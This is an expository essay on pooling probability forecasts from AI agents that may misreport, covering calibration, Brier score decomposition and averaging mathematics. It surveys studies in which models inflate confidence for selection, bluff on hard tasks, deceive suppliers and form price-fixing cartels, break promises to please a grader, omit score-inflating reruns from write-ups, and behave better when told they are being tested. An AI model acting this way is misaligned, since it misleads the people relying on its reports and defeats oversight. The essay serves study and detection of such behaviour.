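# Recovering calibrated judgments from AI agents that misreport

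## Calibration, information and strategic bias

Forecast aggregation combines several probabilities for the same event into one. Meteorologists, economists and intelligence agencies have done it for decades with human experts and statistical models. The forecasters are increasingly AI agents, programs built on large language models, which a decision-maker can question by the dozen at little cost. Pooling their answers usually helps if each agent reports what it believes, but if the agents gain from a particular answer, the pooled probability can have a bias that polling more agents does not remove.

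In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six language-model agents that each propose a contribution to a task, such as a source that might answer a web query, and state the probability that it is relevant. A coordinator passes on only the two contributions with the highest stated probabilities, so an agent gains influence by sounding sure. The researchers froze each contribution, its supporting evidence and the agent's initial confidence, then asked the same model to report again, both under neutral instructions and with a payoff for being selected. The payoff raised stated confidence by 0.218 over the neutral report, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. Averaging the six reports made under the payoff would give a probability that was too high, and adding a seventh agent with the same payoff would not bring it down.

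### Belief and report

An agent's belief is the probability it would give if it had no reason to misreport. Its report is the probability it submits. Strategic bias is a gap between the two that serves one of the agent's goals or that its training rewarded, so the term does not require a conscious intention to deceive. An agent's outside stake is whatever it gains from the pooled answer or the resulting decision, apart from any reward for accuracy.

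Reports also go wrong for reasons unrelated to stakes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin game to distinguish bias and noise from information. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees the first flip should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. All of the variation in those answers is information. A forecaster who sees the first flip but mistakenly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0% or 60%, which averages 30% when the true probability is 25%. This is honest error, a systematic bias that the forecaster does not know about. Another forecaster sees two flips without realising that one belongs to an unrelated coin, and says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. These answers average the correct 25%, but two-thirds of their variance is noise, which has no connection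 with the outcome. Averaging over many independent forecasters reduces this noise.

Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias to estimate these components from real forecasts. They defend the assumption by pointing to proper scoring rules, which pay for accuracy and give the highest expected payment when the report equals the belief. A forecaster paid this way would remove any bias it knew of. But an agent with an outside stake may know its bias and keep it.

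Honest error and strategic bias can produce identical records of past reports and outcomes. Experimenters can separate them by holding the belief fixed and changing the incentive. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not the agent succeeds. They told the model its true chance of success on each task and let it signal high or low confidence. It signalled high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. Honest error cannot explain the 56%, because the model had been told its chance of success.

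The same researchers then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap was 0.192. So half of the overconfidence was present without a fee, perhaps partly because training had rewarded it, and the incentive accounts for the rest.

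### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the channel's forecasts with the rain that fell at 42 places, and found that they were not calibrated. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspected that the bias came from the software the human forecasters used to make adjustments, so it may have been unintentional. Whether or not it was intended, a viewer who knew the record could read "20%" as 5.5%.

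Resolution is the degree to which forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives the same number every day has no resolution. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert describe calibration and resolution as independent, and note that a statistician can always correct poor calibration after the fact, but that this correction does not improve resolution.

The Brier score measures both at once. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into parts:

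Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster uses a handful of distinct values, and write P for one of them, w for the share of forecasts that take that value, f for the frequency with which the event then happens, and b for the overall base rate. The terms are:

- miscalibration: the sum over all values of w(f − P)²
- resolution: the sum over all values of w(f − b)²
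- uncertainty: b(1 − b), which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes the formula easier to use by replacing each forecast with the frequency f that goes with it, which is the best possible relabelling. Miscalibration is how much better the relabelled forecasts score than the originals, and resolution is how much better they score than a constant forecast of the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every proper scoring rule and proves that a better-informed forecaster has higher resolution.

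### A shifted report and an empty one

Suppose an agent faces a long series of questions. Its calibrated beliefs are 20% on half of them and 60% on the other half, so the base rate is 40% and the uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The agent gains if the decision-maker's final probability is high.

One such agent inflates its reports by adding 1 to the log-odds of its belief and converting the result back to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A belief of 20% has log-odds of −1.386, which becomes −0.386, a report of about 40%. A belief of 60% becomes a report of about 80%. Another agent reports 60% every time.

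| Reports | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after the best relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 20% or 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inflated: about 40% or 80% | 0.042 | 0.04 | 0.242 | 0.20 |
| Always 40% (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The inflated agent scores slightly worse than a constant forecast of 40%. A decision-maker who picked agents by raw Brier score would drop it, although its reports contain all the information in the honest agent's reports. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds of each report recovers that information fully. For the agent that always reports 60%, the decision-maker can do no better than read "60%" as 40%, and cannot recover the agent's beliefs. Recovery from the inflated agent requires that the decision-maker know the shift, or be able to estimate it from past outcomes, and that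 the shift stay constant.

The base-rate forecast is hard for real systems to beat, too. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the text of each question and could not search. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate. A small Qwen model did worse than the constant forecast, scoring 0.234. These are older models without access to news, so the figures are a poor guide to how well AI forecasts now. The Qwen result also doesn't show whether that model had no information or, like the inflated agent, had some but reported it with miscalibrated probabilities.

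### Why calibration alone is too weak a goal

The third row of the table is perfectly calibrated but worthless for telling one question from another. A forecaster can also vary its answers and stay calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration*, which treats forecasting as a game where Nature picks any sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. A forecaster who may randomize can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

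A forecaster must randomize to guarantee calibration. If it rained whenever the forecast chance of rain was under 50% and was sunny otherwise, every forecast would miss by at least 50 points, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains. The forecaster can avoid this by settling only the odds in advance, such as an even chance of announcing 30% or 60%, so that the weather cannot depend on which number is drawn.

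One method lets a forecaster become calibrated without any knowledge of meteorology. The forecaster records how often it has rained after each forecast value on a fine grid from 0% to 100%. It then looks for two neighbouring values where rain has come too often for the lower one and too seldom for the higher one. Such a pair must exist unless some value has no error, because it cannot rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities chosen so that, whether or not it rains, the expected increase in one value's error roughly cancels the expected decrease in the other's. An AI agent could build an excellent calibration record this way without revealing anything it knows, which is why *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) does not treat calibration as a test of expertise.

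Calibration is still worth having. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, proved that it is equivalent to a guarantee that anyone who acts on the forecasts, whatever their (bounded) payoffs, will not regret having taken the numbers at face value. But calibrated forecasts can still leave out information that would lead to better decisions. Suppose that acting gains 1 if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. Someone who follows the honest agent acts on the 60% questions and earns 0.1 per question on average. Someone who follows the constant 40% forecast never acts and earns nothing, even though the no-regret guarantee holds for them too.

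Grading agents on calibration can also give them a reason to misreport. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that any calibration measure that can even weakly distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts will sometimes reward a dishonest report. For example, an agent whose 60% reports have come true only half the time might be certain that the next event will happen. The honest report is 100%, but reporting 60% would bring the hit rate of its 60% reports closer to 60%.

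Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. In their account, a forecaster sorts days into bins and labels each bin with a probability. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones has sorted perfectly but labelled badly. Its Brier score is 0.0625, and relabelling the bins 100% and 0% would reduce that to zero. A forecaster who says 50% every day has the right label on its only bin, so relabelling can't improve its score of 0.25.

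Several agents together can distinguish cases that even the best of them cannot distinguish alone, so there is more information to preserve. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which one expert puts the chance of rain at 1/3 for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest, while a second puts it at 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. Both experts are calibrated, which is possible only if the chance of rain was 2/3 in the first third, zero in the middle third and 2/3 in the last. Either expert alone has a Brier score of 0.222, but someone who reads both forecasts together can lower this to 0.148. Any pooling method therefore raises the question of whether the aggregate, the single probability computed from all the reports, can be calibrated and still keep the agents' combined information.

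### Forms of misreport

How much information survives depends heavily on how the agents distort their reports. A constant shift, like the inflated agent's, does the least damage, and language models produce it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and had each send a message about it to a receiver. The instructions rewarded each model for getting the receiver to settle on a value above the truth by a small amount, the model's bias. The models mostly reported the true number plus this bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver with past data can subtract the shift, and the models then gain nothing from it.

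Exaggeration moves reports away from 50%. An agent may exaggerate to look expert or to have more influence on an average. If it doubles its log-odds, it reports 20% as about 6% and 60% as about 69%, and its Brier score rises from 0.20 to about 0.214. This too is reversible, unless the agent reports different beliefs as the same 0% or 100%.

Withholding is worse because the agent says less than it knows, as in the extreme case of the agent that always reports 60%. Economic theory predicts partial withholding in the game that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used. With a bias of 0.12, the most a self-interested sender can credibly reveal is whether the number lies above or below 0.26. The models revealed far more. Trading experiments have also found little withholding so far. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a prompt to behave strategically made agents hold back less than one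 extra word from their public comments, though the experiment could not show whether the agents were unwilling to deceive or unable to.

An agent may also lie only on chosen questions. The model in *The Confidence Game* bluffed on the hard tasks and told the truth on nearly all the easy ones. If the agent in the running example bluffed at that model's 56% rate, it would report 60% on 56% of the occasions when it believes 20%. Its "60%" reports would then come true about 46% of the time, and resolution would fall from 0.04 to about 0.011. Relabelling cannot restore the lost resolution, because bluffs and sincere reports are now in the same bin. Arghal and colleagues found that the behaviour they measured deprived a trusting user of 68% of the possible gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss was due to lost information, which even a user who knew the agent's habits could not recover.

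Misreporting only on certain topics is harder to catch. Suppose an agent is honest on 95% of questions but always reports 60% on the 5% where it has a stake. Its reports on that 5% carry no information, yet across all questions, events it rates at 60% still happen 58.1% of the time. A decision-maker would need over two thousand such reports to distinguish the 1.9-point gap from chance.

Collusion means that agents coordinate their reports, by agreement or because they reason alike. It can go undetected in every agent's individual record. If the second expert in the rain example had copied the first, both would still have been calibrated, and the pair would have scored 0.222 instead of 0.148. Something similar may happen among language models without any agreement. On the more recent Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' squared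 errors.

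## How language models come to misreport

A language model may report something other than what it believes because training gave it a habit of doing so, because the prompt offers a payoff for a certain answer, or because it is pursuing its own goal or an operator's. Anyone pooling reports needs to know which cause applies. A habit tends to persist across questions, so past data can reveal it, but an agent that responds to incentives may change its reports as soon as the incentive changes. If researchers measure a slant without varying the incentive, or what the model believes the incentive to be, the slant may be only a habit.

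### Probabilities that do not add up

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for habitual slants in 16 models from eight developers. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health, with no stated odds. They asked each model for the probability of the good outcome (someone passes the exam) and, separately, for the probability of the bad one (the person does not pass). The two answers should sum to 100. The benchmark's score is

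skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative skew. When a scenario included explicit odds, every model reproduced them correctly, so the skew appears only when a model has to estimate.

However, the formula doesn't measure optimism. It equals the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model that shifts probability from failure to success scores zero. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%:

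| Answers | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Optimistic and consistent | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Overstates whatever the question names | 60 | 60 | +20 |
| Understates whatever the question names | 40 | 40 | −20 |

Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Their formula gives that model a skew of −15, which would make it a pessimist even though it rates success as far more likely than failure. A positive skew shows that a model puts too much probability on the outcomes it is asked about, whether good or bad. GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of 13.1, gave the good outcomes 57% on average and the bad ones 56%.

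This is still a bias, and a decision-maker can remove it by asking both questions and averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second. The result is about 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers were 43% and 49%. These estimates of the chance of success are about three points apart, although the models' skews differ by 21 points. The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody can tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

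To find out where the skew comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions developers made by training them further. The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. Each pair shares its architecture and initial training, so the later training is the likely cause, though the two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness. The comparison is good evidence that training produced the slant, but it does not show that training rewarded overstatement. It also gives no evidence that the models misreported strategically, since none stood to gain from its answers.

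### Habits in weighing other reports

A decision-maker may also have one model read the other agents' reports and decide how much each should count. That model's biases can distort the aggregate even if every report is honest. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues tested this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), using a game in which a chip comes from one of two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. A simulated reporter draws another chip from the same urn and announces its colour, telling the truth 80% of the time. The model isn't given that figure and has to judge the reporter's reliability from a short description.

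In the configuration with the widest gap, the model treated the report as uninformative in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the reporter as Black and in 9% when it described the reporter as white. If the red urn holds 70% red chips and both urns are equally likely at first, an announcement of "red" from this reporter should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. A model that ignores the report stays at 50%. When models did assess the reporter, they trusted the reporter described as Black slightly more, so an audit of only those sessions would miss the problem.

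Arnold and colleagues attribute the refusals to training that discourages models from using race in their judgments. A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusals. Feedback that scored the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds worked much better, reducing the racial gap in trust to below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five configurations.

A model that weighs reports may also favour its own. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and sometimes more so. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models tested on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work. But in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*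 (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories and favoured their own character or model family only slightly.

Researchers disagree about why language models prefer their own output. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies found that the preference persists after controlling for quality and extends to other models of the same family. But a model may favor any familiar text, or it may write in a style it rates highly and favor that style wherever it appears. Under either explanation, self-preference would be a bias without self-interest, but it would still give too much weight to reports from the judge's own family.

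### Answers aimed at the grader

Much of a current model's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automatic, scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do what the grader rewards even where its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is following the grader or the developers' wishes.

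In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs to measure whether it was seeking reward. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers didn't put the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They made the two authorities disagree because, in early trials, a model that learned one authority's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

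After promising a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, both copies faced a coding task that required it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The tendency to side with the grader also grew on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, while the models' preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

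This is evidence of strategy, because both copies had the same task and differed only in their beliefs about who wanted what. It also suggests that reinforcement learning made the models in this run more strategic as training went on. The results come from checkpoints without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests also measured the models' actions, not the probabilities they reported. But a forecaster that behaved this way would presumably report whatever number it thought the grader liked. If its training had rewarded confident answers, it would sound confident regardless of what it believed.

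### Payoffs stated in the prompt

An incentive in the prompt can have a similar effect without any special training, as it did for the six agents that inflated their confidence to get their contributions selected. It is less clear to what extent models work out for themselves how to gain by misreporting. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) studies this with reports that a verifier can check. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. The verifier can check only some of the parts. It checks a part by replacing it several times and measuring how often the answer changes, then penalizes the model by the squared difference between this frequency and the rating.

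Checking only the parts that a model calls important rewards the model for hiding them. Suppose that replacing a part changes the answer half the time, and that the verifier tries three replacements and penalizes the squared difference between the model's rating and the measured frequency. That frequency will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest rating of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.083. A rating of 0 avoids the check and so has no penalty. If the verifier chose parts at random, a checked rating of 0 would have an expected penalty of 0.333, and the honest rating would have the lowest expected penalty.

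A simulated agent that maximized its score hid 36.9% of the parts when each part's chance of being checked was proportional to its rating. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen regardless of rating raised truthful reporting to about 98% without adding checks.

Zhang and colleagues then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports and told them to maximize their expected reward. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models almost always hid everything if high ratings attracted checks and told the truth if checks were random. When they had to infer the best option from a description of the rule, they adapted much less and chose the truthful report much less often.

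The near-deterministic result is weaker evidence of strategy than it looks, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, which they could do by reading a table. The experiment does show that models with no record of bias toward a stated payoff can show it immediately. The difficulty of inferring an incentive may not protect a decision-maker for long. In 20-round games with a running score, the two strongest models hid more when high ratings attracted checks, and the difference appeared early.

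### Goals, and what models leave out

Operators often give an agent a goal without saying how to report. The company Andon Labs tests models by having them run simulated businesses. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a run in which Fable 5 told suppliers that it had competing quotes when it didn't. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes reasoning in which the model called price-fixing unethical and illegal before going ahead, which rules out an innocent mistake. But the model often excused itself by saying that nobody gets hurt in a simulation, so it might behave better in a real business.

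A model may also have preferences that nobody gave it for the task. In an experiment in *Value leakage*, the user asked a Claude model for its most accurate estimate of a quantity, and the number determined what happened to a charitable donation. The estimates shifted toward the number that would produce the morally better outcome. They shifted less when the number determined whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, which suggests that flattery is not the whole explanation. The models may have guessed which result the user wanted, though the request should have made clear that the user wanted an accurate number. Of the findings so far, this is the closest example of a forecaster with an outside stake. A similar design could test whether a model shades forecasts about its developer or its country. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one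 of the researchers suggested that their method of planting opposite beliefs could also reveal secret loyalties, but they have explored such uses very little.

Training can produce a model that conceals its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released, for testing auditors, a model that exploits its graders' biases and hides that it does so. Because its trainers deliberately taught it to hide this, the model is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces concealment.

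Agents can also mislead by omission. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better training technique. Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will typically beat the true average by about 1.2 points. In its private reasoning, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

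A decision-maker who read only these write-ups would overestimate both methods, even though the write-ups were mostly accurate. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so confusion is the least convincing explanation for the reruns. The transcripts contain less evidence about why the write-ups were incomplete.

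### Answering differently when checked

Most ways of catching these biases assume that an agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking, but there is some evidence that recent models do not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, and the line may have acted partly as a reminder to behave well. Still, the task did not change, so the drop shows that Fable 5.2 could avoid cheating but often didn't without the line.

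Developers have had trouble with models recognising tests for at least a year. In one set of safety tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 remarked so often on being tested that Anthropic withheld the full results, because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison 2025). Højmark and colleagues found models that noticed a conflict between grader and user, treated it as a trap, and sided with the user for that reason, which means they would pass an honesty test because they were trying to pass it.

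An agent's good forecasting record on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions that nobody will ever check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Random checks help only if the agent can't tell which questions they cover.

### Whether the biases point the same way

Averaging agents' judgments cancels biases that point in opposite directions but keeps the bias they share. In *OptimismBench*, most of the bias is shared. The 16 skews average +7.5 points, and their average size, ignoring direction, is 9.1, so pooling all the models would remove less than a fifth of the typical skew. Training had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama, which suggests that biases are more likely to cancel across model families than within one. Averaging GPT-5.4 (+10.0) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) would leave a skew of about one point.

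But a pairing that works for one kind of question may fail for another. In a pilot, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. Six of the seven had negative skews, from −13 to −69 points. When the same models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, all seven skews were positive.

The direction of the other biases depends on who benefits. If one coordinator rewards every agent for sounding confident, all the reports shift together, whichever companies built the models. Operators with opposed interests would shift their agents' reports in opposite directions. Self-preference biases judges from different model families in different directions, but copies of one model would favour the same outputs. Models that tailor their answers to their graders will agree to the extent that their developers reward similar answers, and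 a decision-maker outside those companies usually cannot see what they reward.

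## What averaging and trimming do to biased reports

Adding agents to a pool removes some kinds of error and leaves others untouched. A short calculation shows which.

### Bias, noise and the effective number

Suppose n agents answer the same question, and let p be the probability that someone with all their information would give. Each agent reports p plus a bias, which stays the same from question to question, plus an error that averages zero over many questions. Each error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The average report then misses p by the agents' mean bias plus the mean of their errors. The variance of that mean contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n², so

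expected squared error = (mean bias)² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) proved in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that a forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by exactly its mean squared distance from the best forecast.

If the errors are independent, the second term is σ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. If they are correlated, it falls only to ρσ². The bias term does not contain n, so adding agents with the same bias does not reduce it.

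The effective number of agents is how many independent ones would have the same variance: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Take agents with a bias of +0.10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.20:

| Agents | Squared error, ρ = 0 | Squared error, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
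|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.0104 | 0.0302 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0.030 | 2 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are still equivalent to fewer than two, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. The bias contributes 0.010 in every row, and a larger bias would contribute more. The six agents that competed to have their contributions selected raised their stated confidence by 0.218, and a bias of that size would make the bias term 0.048.

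Averaging one model's repeated answers reduces only the noise that differs between them. Similarly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, though repeated estimates help more if the person reconsiders from a different premise. Combining answers from different models works better, but their errors are correlated too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that erred usually picked the same wrong answer.

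### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Even when every agent is honest and calibrated, a weighted average of their forecasts is uncalibrated whenever the forecasts sometimes differ, as Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010). Their *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extended the analysis to forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

In the rain example of Guo and colleagues, the two experts' forecasts average 1/2 in the first and last thirds of the period, when it rains two-thirds of the time, and 1/3 in the middle third, when it never rains. The average has a Brier score of 0.204, which is better than either expert's 0.222 but well short of the 0.148 achievable by using the two forecasts together. Each expert hedges because it lacks some information, and averaging preserves that hedging even where the other expert has the missing information.

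The general proof takes a few lines. Write q for one agent's forecast, a for the average of all the agents' forecasts, and y for the outcome (1 or 0). If an agent is calibrated, the mean of qy over many questions equals the mean of q². Averaging over agents, the mean of ay equals the mean of the agents' average q². But on any one question, the average of the agents' q² is a² plus the variance of their forecasts around a. Therefore

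mean of a(y − a) = mean variance among the agents' forecasts

If the average were calibrated, the left side would be zero, which requires that the agents never disagree. If they disagree, the left side is positive. Since a and y have the same overall mean, events then tend to happen more often than the average indicates when it is high, and less often when it is low. So the average is underconfident, by an amount that grows with the disagreement. In the rain example, both sides equal 1/54.

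An average that is not extreme enough can often be corrected by relabelling its values. In the rain example, reading "1/2" as 2/3 and "1/3" as zero lowers the score to 0.148. This works because the average in the middle third still differs from the average in the others. Relabelling cannot separate different combinations of reports that produce the same average.

Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, construct an aggregate that stays calibrated and keeps as much information as calibration allows. In their example, three situations are equally likely. One expert says 30% in the first two and 70% in the third. Another says 10% in the first and 60% in the other two. Because the first expert is calibrated, the true chances in the first two situations must average 30%, so they sum to 60%. The second expert puts the first situation at 10%, which leaves 50% for the second.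 The aggregate forecasts are therefore 10%, 50% and 70%, while a plain average would give 20%, 45% and 65%.

The decision-maker needs to know how often each situation arises and what each expert says in it. With that information, Tang and Zhang's algorithm can aggregate the reports efficiently if randomization is allowed. Without randomization, even deciding whether two experts' reports can improve at all on a constant base-rate forecast is NP-hard.

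The method also needs the experts to be calibrated, so it fails when they bias their reports strategically. Suppose that only the second expert adds 1 to its log-odds. The decision-maker would then calculate the middle situation's probability as 37% from the first expert's 30% group and 91% from the second expert's 60% group. The contradiction exposes the misreport. If both experts add 1, the two estimates are 84% and 74%, which are much closer to each other but both far from the correct 50%.

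### A claim that accuracy payments bias calibrated agents

Wang (2026) argues in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* that calibrated agents with positively correlated beliefs, each scored by the Brier rule, will systematically underreport events with a base rate below 50%, but the argument contradicts its own assumptions. In a simulation with five agents, a belief correlation of 0.5 and a base rate of 30%, Wang reports a mean bias of −0.375 in the aggregate and 7.25 times as many missed events as under truthful reporting. If the argument were right, a standard reward for accuracy, the usual remedy for misreporting, would itself create strategic bias.

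Wang defines an agent's belief b as the probability of the event given the agent's private information. When such an agent believes 40%, the event happens 40% of the time, so E[y | b] = b. The theorem requires E[y | b] ≠ b. It gets this from a further assumption, that the true probability given everyone's beliefs is their average. For two agents this means

E[y | b₁] = ½(b₁ + E[b₂ | b₁])

Calibration makes the left side b₁, so E[b₂ | b₁] = b₁. The same reasoning for the other agent gives E[b₁ | b₂] = b₂. The mean of b₁b₂ therefore equals both the mean of b₁² and the mean of b₂², so the mean of (b₁ − b₂)² is zero. This means the two agents always agree, so neither has any reason to shade its report. If they ever disagree, either the beliefs are uncalibrated or the average is not the true probability. This is Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem again. Wang cites their paper but describes averaging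 as preserving calibration when forecasts are independent.

The claimed downward bias does not follow even without calibration. If an agent reports E[y | b], its average report equals the base rate, whatever the correlation. The constant downward shift in Wang's proof comes from an algebra error. Lowering every report by δ changes the agent's expected score by −δ² + 2δE[b − y]. Mean belief equals the base rate in this model, so the last term is zero and the score is highest at δ = 0. Wang's derivation contains b(1 − y) − (1 − b)y, which simplifies to b − y, but the next line gives its mean as E[b] − 2E[by].

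The figure of −0.375 is hard to interpret because Wang gives no formula for it. It cannot be the mean report minus the mean belief, since the mean belief is 0.3 and reports cannot go below zero, which makes that difference at least −0.3. It might be the shortfall only when the event happened, or a shift that the simulation applied before cutting reports off at zero. For the same number of agents and the same correlation, other tables in the paper give a bias of −0.357, a bias of magnitude 0.060, and a theoretical bias of magnitude 0.027. The table with −0.357 also gives −0.353 at zero correlation, where the theory predicts no bias, so correlation is not the main cause of whatever the simulation is measuring.

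Wang's results on real data also suggest this. Five classifiers looked for network intrusions and card fraud in three datasets, and their predictions had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. On Wang's account, correlations this high should make the problem severe, but the aggregate's calibration error under the Brier mechanism was only 0.001 to 0.018. The disagreement formula predicts roughly this result, because when agents almost always agree, their average can be only slightly underconfident.

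An underconfident average can cause missed events when the threshold for acting is above the base rate. In the rain example, someone who prepares only when the average forecast exceeds 60% would never prepare, even though the chance of rain is 67% on two-thirds of days. This problem has nothing to do with incentives, and relabelling fixes it.

### Log-odds pooling and extremizing

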